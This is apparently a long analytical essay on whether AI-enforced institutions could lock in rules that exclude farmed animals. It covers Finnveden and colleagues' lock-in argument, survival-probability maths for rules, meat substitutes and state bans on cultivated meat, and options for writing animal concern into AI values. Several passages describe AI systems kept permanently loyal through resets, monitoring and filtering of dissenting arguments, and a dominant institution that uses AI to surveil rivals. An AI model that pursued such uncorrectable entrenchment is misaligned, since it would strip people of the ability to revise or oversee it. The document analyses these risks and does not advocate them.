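Participants should know that their assistant's defaults may vary, and they should be free to leave the trial. Some will switch the assistant off, and they are likely to be the people who disliked its choices most. The authority should therefore keep recording these people's purchases, if they agree, and count them in their original group. Otherwise, if everyone who objected to a default left, the results would make it look as if the default had changed their minds.

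## Judge how long AI-enforced rules could last

Even if most citizens came to dislike hen cages over the next thirty years, the rules that allow them would still have to change. Those rules might last much longer if AI carried them out instead of people, who retire, disagree and sometimes disobey. The fullest case for this is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by Forethought, a research group on the long-term effects of AI.

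### Storing, applying and defending a set of values

Finnveden and colleagues' argument assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that, with AGI, an institution could preserve a detailed statement of its values, carry it out faithfully, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Preserving values is the easiest part. A text records only a little of what its writer thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. But an AI system could spend months learning how an institution's founders would apply their words to unusual cases, and the institution could then store the trained system. Extra copies would protect it from damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check, a majority vote among three copies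 goes wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and among five copies about once in 100,000. The food authority could therefore keep its founders' whole understanding of "customary practice" as well as the phrase itself. If a company applied in sixty years to farm an animal that nobody farms today, the authority could start up the stored system and ask how the founders would have applied the phrase.

Carrying out the values faithfully is harder, because it requires aligned AI. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution would need only a fairly easy version of alignment. Its systems' values would only have to be close to the intended ones, and the systems would not have to be more capable than people or cheaper than unaligned rivals. Even then, a system has to keep learning as it works, and learning might change its values. The institution could guard against this by often resetting systems to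 a tested state. For a hard decision, it could brief several fresh copies in different ways and compare their answers.

If an argument regularly made the systems doubt the founding principles, the institution could train simpler systems to recognise it and keep it away from the others. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that such methods would block changes that come from moral reflection as well as from error. For animals, this is the most worrying part of the argument. Suppose one of the authority's systems analyses thousands of hours of footage and concludes that hens' suffering should count for its own sake. Because the authority's statute requires it to serve citizens' preferences, a routine check would treat the new view as a fault and reset the system. A human inspector who reached the same view would keep it and might make it public.

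To show that an institution could prevent disruption, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one with uncontested military and economic power. It could keep copies of everything essential around the world, so no local disaster would destroy it. Loyal AI systems could cheaply watch anyone who might build weapons or a rival institution. They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

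They are more confident about storage and defence than about alignment and drift. They also say their argument is mainly about what is feasible, not what is likely. Most people might refuse to build an institution they could not later change, or might come to agree about values after enough thought. But they also allow that stability might arrive by default if people stopped ageing, technology stopped advancing and AI could pursue any goal equally well.

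The food authority could not defend itself in this way, because it has no army and parliament can amend its statute. It could still store its founders' values and apply them without drift until parliament changed the statute. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill points out that lock-in doesn't require a world government. One country could have AI enforce a constitution within its own borders, and two countries could have their AI systems enforce a treaty between them.

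### What ended earlier institutions

Finnveden and colleagues list four causes that have brought down states: outside intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They think AI could weaken or remove all of them. Some of these causes have helped animals much more than others.

Outside pressure can end institutions that were meant to last, as when foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Conquest has no obvious record of improving the treatment of farm animals, but peaceful influence has done better. A British committee's ideas helped to shape Swedish law, and California's sales rules affect how farmers in Iowa keep pigs. AI enforcement within one country would not stop this kind of influence, but an AI-enforced treaty might. The Swiss government warned that welfare rules for imported food would breach its trade agreements.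 Today, a government that wants such rules can ignore an agreement or withdraw from it. If AI systems designed to uphold such an agreement ran customs in both countries, the government might have to wait until the other country agreed to a change.

Researchers disagree about the effect of ageing and death. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. In democracies, new generations of voters may matter more. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on people who form their values afresh, and that we could lose it if we designed new minds to share our present views.

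The Swiss vote on factory farming gives weak support to the idea that views change as younger generations replace older ones, since younger voters were more in favour than older voters. But people may also grow more cautious about farm reform as they age. AI enforcement wouldn't stop one generation of voters from replacing another, unless AI also led to much longer lives. It would, however, end turnover among officials. An AI system doing the job of a committee chairman could keep refusing to hold a hearing long after a human chairman would have retired.

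Technological change has had large effects on animals, both good and bad. Tractors spared millions of horses from hard labour, while antibiotics and new feeds let farmers keep chickens indoors. *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in* argues that societies build new norms into their policies, infrastructure and institutions during major economic transitions. If so, rules that a government writes while AI is transforming the economy may last unusually long. AI is likely to speed up technological change before ending it. Finnveden and colleagues expect technology to stop being a source of change only when little is left to invent, or when one coalition is so powerful that no invention could help its rivals overtake it.

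Animals cannot rebel, but the people who enforce rules about them can weaken those rules by refusing to enforce them. Soldiers and security forces have more of this power, and many coups succeed because they join in or stand aside. A state with AI soldiers and police would not face that danger.

### People who refuse, leak or acquit

In October 2022, a jury in Utah acquitted two members of the group Direct Action Everywhere who had taken two piglets from a farm owned by the pork company Smithfield. The Intercept (2022) reported that prosecutors valued the piglets at $42.20 each. Wayne Hsiung, one of the defendants, told reporters that the jury had freed a man who walked into a factory farm and took piglets without the owner's consent. Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, so the acquittal does not show whether the jurors sympathised with the defendants or found a gap in the evidence.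 An AI system that only compared footage of the removal with a definition of theft could not have acquitted them out of sympathy.

Human decisions also take time, and circumstances can change before they are made. In March 2026, activists broke into Ridglan Farms, a Wisconsin company that bred beagles for research. The last dogs left on 12 August after a years-long campaign and legal battle, according to Polcyn (2026), in *Ridglan Farms beagles*. More than 2,100 had left since 1 May. Polcyn reported in October that 47 people charged over the break-in had made their first appearance in court. An automated system might have punished everyone in March, but the prosecutor can still drop charges, a jury can acquit and a judge can be lenient, all knowing that the dogs are gone.

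But discretion has probably harmed farmed animals more often than it has helped them, because prosecutors rarely bring cruelty cases against farms. If Leahy is right that poor enforcement is the main problem, strict AI enforcement could prevent far more suffering than sympathetic jurors have.

But where the law permits the suffering, reform may depend on an employee who objects. Suppose the authority used to employ 200 people who saw disturbing but lawful footage, and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking some of it in a given year. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year was

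$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

If automation leaves five such people, the chance of a leak falls to about 2.5%, even if each is as willing to leak as before. Managers also learn that something is wrong with a practice when a third of the inspectors refuse to approve it.

### What a small yearly chance of change does

The earlier calculation for the authority's statute works for any rule with a constant yearly chance $p$ of changing. The rule survives $n$ years with probability

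$$(1-p)^n$$

and lasts $1/p$ years on average.

| Yearly chance of change | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | under 0.01% | 50 years |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 10,000 years |

A small cut in the yearly chance that a rule ends matters most when that chance is already low. Lowering it from 2% to 1.9% adds less than three years to the rule's average life, while lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500 years. Losing a route to reform therefore extends a rule's life most in an institution with few routes left.

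An assessor will not know $p$, and averaging its plausible values would be a mistake. Suppose 2% and 0.1% seem equally likely. The rule then has a 30% chance of lasting 500 years, nearly all of it from the case where $p$ is 0.1%. Putting the average of 1.05% into the formula would give only 0.5%. Waiting for evidence would not help much, because if the rule stayed the same for ten years, the probability that $p$ is 0.1% would rise only from 50% to 55%.

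The formula assumes that the chance of change is constant and that each year is independent of the others, but real reforms tend to cluster. The chance may also fall over time. An institution that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for twenty more, and then for forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of change is 2% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The rule then has about a 67% chance of never changing, even though for the first ten years it looks the same as a rule whose chance of change stays at 2%.

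AI could also make change more likely for a while. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technological progress and shifts of power. If ten years' worth of events happened in one year, a 2% yearly chance of change would become about 18%. There might then be a few turbulent years when reform was unusually easy, followed by a long stable period that preserved whatever rules were in force when it began.

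The formula also doesn't measure whether a change is good. Parliament might weaken the rule on cages instead of tightening it. If campaigners had already won a ban, the same stability would protect it from repeal.

### Why leaving animals out causes no strain

People left out of an arrangement usually cause trouble for it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. Throughout history, owners of capital and workers have needed each other. Carvalho warns that if AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have a reason to undo twentieth-century reforms. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

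Farmed animals have never had that kind of leverage. A farm needs its hens, but a hen cannot refuse to lay until she gets more space, and she cannot vote, negotiate or move to another country. She may lay fewer eggs when conditions are bad enough, but the farmer has a reason to improve conditions only as long as the extra eggs cover the cost.

An institution therefore doesn't need secret police to exclude hens. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has to watch for people who might build weapons, found a rival power or escape into space, but hens pose none of these threats. A free and popular government could exclude animals for centuries while its citizens lived well and saw nothing wrong, so someone who looked only for repression would miss this kind of lock-in.

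People who study the long-term future can overlook animals too. Finnveden and colleagues give four examples of goals an institution might preserve, none of them about animals: democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, and the wishes of some group of humans. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, object to defining concern for the long-term future as concern for humans and their descendants, and argue that the definition should cover all sentient beings.

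Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, estimated in March 2026 that AGI has about a 30% chance of going well for animals if it goes well for humans. His main reason is that developers will probably align it with something close to the values of an average person today, which permit factory farming. If those values became locked in, concern for animals would stop spreading. His standard for going well requires both that animals' lives improve and that they have more good experiences than bad ones overall, so the 30% is not his estimate of the chance of improvement alone. He was thinking mainly of wild animals, had spent only a few days on the question, and said he was very uncertain.

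Other people gave very different answers that month. In Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), an online debate, one contributor's estimate was about 70%, according to a summary written partway through. A few others thought nobody could answer the question because the future could unfold in too many ways. Participant Lee Wall argued that the outcome depends on how much AI helps animal campaigners, and that a concentration of power could shut them out. That connects animals to Carvalho's worry, since campaigners who lost their own leverage could do little for hens. Wall would not call such a world good for humans, which may explain part of the disagreement about the numbers.

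### Drift, rivalry and reinterpretation

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values would stay fixed just because AI systems do not die. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, nations and firms can live indefinitely and still change their values, and that software "rots" although it never ages. Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer, because an AI system could be restored to an earlier state and a firm's staff could not. But a system restored after sixty years would have no knowledge of what had changed, so someone would have to brief it, and the briefing could sway its decision. Comparing several briefings might help, but nobody has run an AI-enforced institution for long enough to find out. Drift in values would not necessarily help animals, since random changes could make an authority more tolerant of cages.

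Competition between countries might also prevent lock-in. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), writes that technology could remove many sources of change, including death, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. He thinks technology is less likely to remove military competition, because governments could still attack or threaten each other. That competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up territory, or if defence became much easier than attack. Karnofsky calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it.

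Continued competition might not be good for animals. Karnofsky describes one possible future in which the most productive and aggressive beings crowd out the rest, and they would have little reason to spend resources on animal welfare. A country that gives hens more space, for example, pays more for its eggs than its rivals do. But competing countries can also try different rules and learn from the results. Hanson warns that any central body strong enough to limit competition between values could freeze those values itself.

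Much of this dispute is about extremely long periods. Hanson notes, for instance, that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Lock-in could do enormous harm to animals long before then. At the 2024 rate, slaughterhouses would kill about 8.8 trillion land animals in a century.

Rules can also change when people reinterpret them without rewriting them. American officials could extend the federal slaughter law to poultry by reading it differently. MacAskill compares an AI system that preserved a constitution's original meaning to summoning the ghosts of the people who wrote it to interpret it. Whether such a system would block this kind of reform depends on what the institution had stored. If it stored the founders' verdicts, fish that they had ignored would stay unprotected, but if it stored their general aim of preventing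 needless cruelty, new evidence that fish feel pain might lead the system to protect them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the line between drift and a proper response to new facts depends on the original goal. An assessor can test which was stored by giving the system a case the founders never considered, first without and then with strong evidence that the animal suffers. If the evidence makes no difference, the system is probably applying a fixed verdict.

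### Whether the rules are already this stable

People have excluded farmed animals for a very long time without AI. Hannah McKay, an animal welfare researcher who took part in the March debate, observed that wealthy societies industrialised animal farming while their citizens reported more concern for animals. If the exclusion is already close to permanent, AI enforcement may make little difference.

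The survival formula gives this view some support. If factory farming had faced a constant 2% chance of ending each year, it would have had only a 16% chance of lasting ninety years. With a 0.1% yearly chance of ending, it would have had a 91% chance of lasting that long. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 85% confident in the lower one. But factory farming is a well-known example partly because it has lasted, and its yearly chance of ending may have changed a lot since the 1930s.

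Particular practices have been less stable. Britain banned veal crates and sow stalls, and California banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, although neither place stopped treating farmed animals as property. The yearly chance that a rule changes may therefore be a few per cent for a rule on cages, and 0.1% or less for the rule that only humans' interests count.

If AI enforcement cut the yearly chance of changing the cage rule from 2% to 0.1%, the rule's chance of lasting a century would rise from 13% to 90%. If it cut the yearly chance of changing who counts from 0.1% to 0.01%, that rule's chance of lasting a century would rise only from 90% to 99%. But if published footage and honest assistants raised the yearly chance of changing who counts from 0.1% to 1%, that rule's chance of lasting a century would fall from 90% to 37%. The food authority therefore risks most when it automates rules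 that people were already on the way to changing, and AI could help most with the exclusion that people have hardly begun to question.

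## Ask whether new food technology would change farming anyway

Estimates of how long a rule about cages might last assume that people will go on farming hens, but they may not. A chicken turns only about an eighth of the calories it eats into meat and uses the rest to keep warm, move about and grow bones and feathers. If AI helped companies make a substitute that people liked as much and could buy for less, farms would lose their customers. It would then hardly matter how the food authority counted preferences or whether its rules ever changed.

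### Where meat substitutes stand

Plant-based meat, usually soy, pea or wheat protein shaped to resemble meat, is the largest of these businesses. Global sales of plant-based meat and seafood were about $6.6 billion in 2025, three times the 2015 figure before adjusting for inflation, according to the plant-based volume of the *2026 State of the Industry report* (Battle, Carter and colleagues, 2026). The series comes from the Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes meat substitutes. The $6.6 billion is probably less than 1% of what the world spends on meat and fish. US sales are falling, and the products still don't match meat on taste or price.

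Fermentation uses microbes to produce food. Some companies grow fungi as food, and the British brand Quorn has sold fungus protein since 1985. Others engineer microbes to produce a particular animal protein. Cheesemakers traditionally took rennet, which contains an enzyme that curdles milk, from the stomachs of calves, but engineered microbes now produce that enzyme for most cheese made in the United States. Milk proteins made by microbes have been sold there since about 2020 but remain a niche product.

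Cultivated meat is made of animal cells grown in a tank of nutrients. According to GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026), seven companies have permission to sell it somewhere, and it is legal to sell in Singapore, Australia and most of the United States. Upside Foods began supplying a mixture of cultivated chicken and plant ingredients to Californian restaurants, company canteens and universities in November 2026. Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*, reports that the company prices it like premium organic chicken and can make more than a million pounds of it a year. The average American eats about 100 pounds of chicken a year, so a million pounds would supply roughly 10,000 people.

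The cost of cultivated meat has fallen a long way. The first cultivated burger, in 2013, cost €250,000. Mosa Meat, the Dutch company behind it, says it has since cut its costs by a factor of 100,000. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) calculates that this comes to about €8 a pound. Friedrich, who founded GFI, also quotes an analyst who has reviewed five companies' cost models. The analyst thinks all five could match the price of conventional meat with the cells and nutrients they have now, if they had commercial-scale factories.

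That "if" is uncertain. GFI acknowledges a lack of reliable data on the cost of equipment and factories. Investors have also become much more cautious. According to Flynn (2026) in *Sunday Edition*, cultivated meat and seafood companies raised over $2.5 billion from 2021 to 2023, but only $73.9 million in 2025. Friedrich blames the shortage of capital and slow regulators rather than the science. He may be right, but companies that can't afford factories still won't be able to sell cheap chicken.

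### What AI has contributed

AI seems well suited to part of this work. Suppose a nutrient mixture has 30 ingredients and each can have one of three concentrations. That gives

$$3^{30} \approx 206 \text{ trillion}$$

possible recipes, far more than any laboratory could try. A model can learn from the recipes tested so far, predict which untested ones would grow cells cheaply, and suggest the next batch. Software can search combinations of plant ingredients in the same way. NotCo, a Chilean company that makes plant-based foods with Kraft Heinz, built its business on this idea.

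AI's contribution so far is much harder to judge. GFI lists AI among the main tools that companies use to speed up production, and reports that several have cut the cost of their nutrient mixture to $0.20 a litre or less, a fall of over 99% in a few years. But it doesn't say how much of that fall came from AI. Upside's chief executive credits cheaper nutrients and the removal of animal serum from the mixture. Even if an AI system did ten years of laboratory work in one, companies would still have to wait for steel tanks, loans and permits.

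The goal designers give the AI also matters. Software designed to find a cheap, low-carbon dinner may well recommend chicken, and the low-emission menu Thomas and colleagues tested did not measurably reduce the use of animals.

### AI on the farm

Farmers can use AI as well. *Precision livestock farming* means monitoring animals continuously with cameras, microphones and other sensors, and adjusting their feed, air or treatment in response. Microphones in a pig barn can pick up coughing before a worker notices that the pigs are ill. Camera systems estimate chickens' weight, so the farmer can send the birds to slaughter when they are most profitable. On some shrimp farms, underwater microphones detect the sound of feeding, and the feeder stops when the shrimp stop eating.

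All of this can lower costs, because the farm wastes less feed, loses fewer animals and needs fewer workers. It can also help the animals. In a 2016 study, Marian Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, and her colleagues filmed flocks of broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. From how the flocks moved in the first 7 to 10 days of the birds' lives, they could identify those likely to become infected with *Campylobacter* bacteria, much earlier than the usual laboratory tests could. Automated feeders also make it easier to keep sows in groups, which removes one of the industry's arguments for crates. Each sow wears an electronic tag and gets her own ration in a closed stall, so the others can't drive her away from her food.

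Detecting a problem doesn't mean the farmer will fix it. A farmer has a reason to treat a cough that slows growth, but not to relieve boredom if it doesn't affect growth. Many of the products are also unproven. In a 2021 review, Anna Stygar and colleagues found 129 sensors on the market that could help assess the welfare of dairy cows, but independent researchers had validated only 18 of them.

Better monitoring may also let farms keep more animals in the same space. European Union law already allows this for broilers. The basic limit is 33 kilograms of chicken per square metre. Farms that control heat, humidity and gases such as ammonia can go up to 39, and those that also have low death rates and a clean inspection record can go up to 42. If birds reach 2.5 kilograms, a barn of 1,000 square metres can hold 13,200 of them at the lowest limit and 16,800 at the highest. If sensors cut the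 share that die early from 5% to 3.5%, deaths fall from 660 to 588, but 3,600 more birds live in the barn and each has about a fifth less room.

It is hard to tell whether that is worse overall. Dawkins and colleagues (2004) studied 2.7 million broilers from ten companies that kept flocks at different densities, and found that conditions such as humidity and litter affected the birds' welfare more than density did. But at the highest densities, the birds jostled each other more and fewer of them walked well. Sensors that kept the air and litter in good condition could therefore help the birds a lot, provided the farm didn't use the improvement to justify adding more of them. Early detection of disease would also stop some outbreaks, but any outbreak the sensors missed would spread through a larger flock. If only the farm sees the readings, outsiders cannot tell whether the birds are better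 off overall.

### A race between falling prices

Cheaper farming also moves the target for substitutes. Suppose a substitute costs $r$ times as much as chicken, its cost falls by a fraction $s$ each year, and the cost of chicken falls by a fraction $f$. The two prices meet after

$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln\frac{1-f}{1-s}}$$

years. If the substitute starts at twice the price and gets 10% cheaper each year while chicken stays the same, it catches up in about 7 years. If AI also makes chicken 5% cheaper each year, it takes about 13. If both fall by 10%, the substitute never catches up. Chicken farming has already had decades of breeding and engineering to cut its costs, so the substitutes probably have more room to improve. But nobody knows either rate well enough to name a date.

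Equal prices might not end animal farming. People pay extra for foods they like, and a new product can add to an old one instead of replacing it. The sociologist Richard York argues that fossil fuels helped whaling continue, although many people believe they saved the whales by replacing whale oil. Fossil fuels powered faster whaling ships, and industrial chemistry turned whale oil into margarine. York concludes that whaling declined only after whalers had killed most of the whales. Similarly, plant-based meat sales have tripled since 2015, and the number of land animals killed has continued to rise.

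### Laws against substitutes

Governments can also protect farming from cheaper rivals. By mid-2026, eight US states, home to a little over a fifth of Americans, had bans on cultivated meat in force. *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation* (Stone, Christopherson and Whitest) gives the details for each state. The table also includes the European Union's new naming rules.

| Where | What the law restricts | For how long |
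|---|---|---|
| Alabama, Florida, Montana, Nebraska | Cultivated meat | No end date |
| Mississippi | Cultivated meat and cultivated dairy | No end date |
| Indiana | Cultivated meat | Until 30 June 2027 |
| Texas | Cultivated meat | Until 1 September 2027 |
| South Dakota | Cultivated meat | Until 30 June 2031 |
| Louisiana | Cultivated food, and milk proteins from microbes | Starts only if the US Supreme Court upholds such bans |
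| European Union | The word "meat" and 31 related names on substitutes | From 19 August 2029, with no end date |

Italy has banned cultivated meat since 2023. At least 23 US states have labelling rules for substitutes, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *Alternative Proteins* (2026). Ohio restricts what schools can buy, and South Dakota mostly bars the use of state money to research or promote cultivated protein.

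The politicians behind the bans have been fairly open about their reasons. When Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed the first one in May 2024, he said, "We will save our beef," and the state's agriculture commissioner spoke of protecting farmers (Reason, *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit*). DeSantis also said he was protecting consumers from a plan by "the global elite" (Quartz, *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*). *Meat Is Dead* (Mortazavi 2026) concludes that the main motive for such laws is economic protectionism, along with deeper cultural anxieties.

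Nebraska classifies cultivated meat as "adulterated" food, a category people normally associate with contamination. South Dakota's governor vetoed a bill to do the same, according to CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026). The governor instead signed a five-year ban, and legislators had also rejected a ten-year one. These differences matter for lock-in because Texas's ban will expire unless legislators renew it, while Nebraska's has no end date.

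Upside is challenging the bans in Florida and Texas. In March 2026 a federal appeals court found that federal poultry law probably does not override Florida's ban, which the judges compared to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal* (2026). Upside's remaining argument is that Florida unconstitutionally discriminated against out-of-state businesses, citing officials' own remarks as evidence. National Law Review's *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban* (2026) reports that in July the state was asking the judge to dismiss that claim too. A similar claim is going ahead in Texas, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

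Animal advocates have reason to be wary of a ruling that sharply limits a state's power to decide what food can be sold within its borders. Such a ruling could get rid of Florida's ban, but it could also help the pork industry attack California's Proposition 12, which depends on the same power. Upside's claim of deliberate discrimination is narrower, so it could succeed without weakening Proposition 12.

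The European rules restrict what products can be called rather than whether they can be sold. NOVA Consumer Lab's *The Naming of Meat Alternatives under EU Food Law* explains that a company won't be able to sell a "plant-based steak" but can still sell a "veggie burger". Cultivated products won't be allowed to use the reserved names either, although the EU has not yet authorised any such products. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies the restrictions on the grounds that livestock farming is essential to rural areas and vulnerable to competition, that meat names have cultural significance, and that shoppers need to know what they are buying. The last is a fair concern if shoppers are confused. GFI replies that surveys consistently show Europeans support using these names for plant-based products.

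Not all governments favour farming, though. China, Denmark, Germany, Portugal and Spain include plant-based foods in their national food strategies. The food authority could have as much influence by deciding what to buy. If its software defined "meat" as the edible parts of animals and its school menus required meat twice a week, no substitute could qualify, however cheap it was. The US Department of Agriculture already buys surplus farm products to support prices. If this purchasing were automated, it could keep large numbers of hens in barns after most customers had stopped buying eggs.

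### Ending the practice without changing the rule

Suppose every chicken farm in the invented country closes because everyone buys substitutes instead. The authority would still count only humans, so if a company later applied to farm octopuses, the rules would not protect the octopuses. Tractors replaced horses, and engineered microbes later replaced calf rennet, without anyone having to decide what people owed to the animals.

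This would still be an enormous improvement for the hens. An assessor should therefore estimate separately how likely the practice is to end and how likely the rule of counting is to change. A forecast of cheap cultivated chicken mainly affects the first estimate.

### Whether it matters how farming ends

Dello-Iacovo (2022), in *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories*, asks whether the way animal farming ends would affect how people treat animals afterwards. He was then a researcher at the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to care about more kinds of beings. He distinguishes a *social* end, driven mainly by changing moral views, from a *technological* end, driven mainly by better substitutes for animal products. He calls the end social if removing half of the social efforts would be more likely to prevent it than removing half of the technological efforts. In practice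 the two kinds of effort help each other, and he thinks present trends point towards a technological end.

He prefers a social end mostly because concern for farmed animals could extend to other beings. People who gave up chicken because they cared about chickens might also care about wild animals, or about AI systems that could suffer. Those who just switched to something cheaper might care no more than before, and might even learn to wait for technology whenever doing the right thing is inconvenient. A technological end might also be easier to reverse, since farming could return if the economics changed. Dello-Iacovo offers some survey evidence that moral reasons last longer. Among current vegetarians and vegans, 68% mention animal protection as a motive, compared with 27% of former ones. But current ones also mention health and the environment more often, and some may have found their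 moral reasons only after they changed their diet.

Britain's abolition of slavery suggests that a moral movement can win against economic interests. Dello-Iacovo cites historians who found that the number of enslaved people and their output were still rising at the time of abolition, and an estimate that abolition cost Britain 5% of its national income. But farmed animals cannot campaign for themselves as enslaved people did.

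Ending animal farming through social change may also take a very long time. The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has barely changed since about 2000. In one survey, 47% of Americans supported banning slaughterhouses, but when other researchers warned people that they would have to explain their answer, only 8% did. At the 2024 rate, about 88 billion land animals would be killed in each year of delay.

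If technology ended animal farming, that might by itself change attitudes too. Bastian and colleagues found that people who expect to eat an animal tend to rate its mind lower. Someone who no longer eats chicken has less need to believe that chickens feel little, so she may find it easier to condemn what she used to do. Dello-Iacovo accepts that this could start a virtuous cycle. But he also mentions a Sentience Institute study in which awareness of animal-free food technology seemed to reduce people's opposition to animal farming, perhaps because they thought the problem would solve itself.

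Dello-Iacovo says these arguments have moved him only slightly towards preferring a social end. A rough calculation shows why the choice is hard. Suppose technology could end farming in 20 years and social change in 50. The slower route costs another 30 years of slaughter, or about 2.6 trillion land animals. Suppose also that farming is 20 percentage points more likely to return after a technological end, and that if it did, it would return soon and at its present size. The slower route saves more animals only if

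$$0.2 \times 88 \text{ billion} \times T > 2.6 \text{ trillion}$$

where $T$ is the number of years of farming that would follow. That requires $T$ to be more than about 150 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next century should prefer the faster route on these numbers. Someone who thinks a bad outcome could be locked in for thousands of years might prefer the slower one.

AI could change this calculation by setting a deadline. If developers or governments fix the values of powerful AI systems within ten or twenty years, what people think of animals at that time may matter more than how animal farming eventually ends. Dello-Iacovo sees reasons both to build moral concern for animals and to end farming quickly by any means. Widespread moral concern would probably carry over into the systems' values. But if farming were still normal when the systems took on those values, they might continue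 it more efficiently.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Historical evidence is mixed on whether people condemn what they no longer do. Californians ate very little horsemeat when they voted in 1998 to ban the slaughter of horses for food, but people also keep horses as companions, which may explain the vote better. Few people in Denver buy fur, yet the city's voters rejected a ban on selling new fur products.

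The Sentience Institute study measured how people respond to learning about substitutes, but eating them for a year may have quite a different effect. To measure that effect, the food authority could run a trial that randomly assigns households to four groups: one would get cheap substitutes, one would see footage of farms, one would get both and one neither. After a year, the authority would ask everyone how much they think chickens feel and whether it should count hens' interests.

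The study should also measure concern for an animal that the substitutes don't replace, such as shrimp. If households with cheap substitutes became more concerned about shrimp as well as chickens, ending animal farming through technology would look much better than Dello-Iacovo fears. If they ate less chicken but became no more willing to give any animal moral weight, his worry would be justified. Ending the discount and waiting another year would show whether people went back to eating chicken, and whether those who had seen the footage were less likely to.

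The American bans on cultivated meat could provide a larger, rougher test. Those in Indiana and Texas are due to expire in 2027, and those in Nebraska and Alabama have no end date. Researchers could survey people in all four states before the first two bans expire and again a few years later, to see whether attitudes to farm animals diverge once cultivated meat is on sale in some of the states. So little of it is available that the difference might be too small to detect at first, and politicians in Indiana and Texas could renew their bans.

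## Choose which values to fix and which to leave open

Even if cheap substitutes closed every farm in the invented country, the food authority would still consider only human interests. A designer who worries about that may want to write concern for animals into the system permanently. That would also be lock-in, and the designer might be mistaken about what animals need or what people owe them. But she can fix values at several levels of detail, and she has less to get right if she specifies less.

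| What the designer fixes | What the statute might say | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about animals | Serve citizens' preferences | Animals go on counting only when citizens want them to |
| A minimum concern | Prevent serious suffering in any animal when this costs little | People treat the minimum as all that animals are owed |
| A general principle | Reduce suffering and increase happiness in all sentient beings | The principle is wrong, or it justifies something nobody expected |
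| An outcome | Replace all livestock farming with cultivated meat | A better option turns up and the authority can't take it |

Leaving all values open isn't fully neutral, because a statute that requires the authority to serve citizens' preferences already determines whose interests count. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) similarly argues that an AI company that trains its models to avoid racism and sexism, but not to consider animals' suffering, implicitly assumes that animals' interests can be ignored.

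### The case for a minimum

The main argument for a minimum comes from Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer's *AI Alignment*. Their premise about preventing harm with little sacrifice rules out only the view that a hen's suffering doesn't matter at all. Someone can accept it while eating meat and believing that a hen matters a thousand times less than a person.

The rest of the argument is about how developers train models. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, animals are missing from the technical side of three common methods: training on human feedback; *constitutional AI*, in which a model revises its own answers to fit a list of written principles; and *deliberative alignment*, in which a model learns a set of rules and reasons about them before it answers. Tse and his co-authors expect models trained in these ways to spread harmful attitudes and false information about animals. People may absorb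 both, since they increasingly learn from chatbots and form emotional bonds with them.

Developers could include animals without new technology. Animal Ethics points out that they could put the minimum into the instructions for human raters, the list of principles or the safety rules they already use. Anthropic, for example, mentions the welfare of animals and all sentient beings in the constitution for its Claude models.

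*AI Alignment* recommends low-cost policies to companies and governments, and other advocates have made similar proposals. Animal Ethics wants companies to publish the principles they train on, and wants independent auditors to check how AI systems affect animals. It also wants self-driving vehicles to change routes to spare animals when the burden is minimal. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to develop AI for purposes that harm animals unnecessarily and unjustifiably. They warn that a vague or half-hearted mention of animals could do more harm than good.

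The Center for Reducing Suffering proposes adding risks to animals to the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. It notes that an EU treaty already requires lawmakers to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings. Yet European farms still keep hens in cages, which shows how little a general statement can achieve by itself. The Center also wants laws against certain kinds of AI-assisted factory farming. These could cost farmers a lot, so the low-cost premise alone would not justify them.

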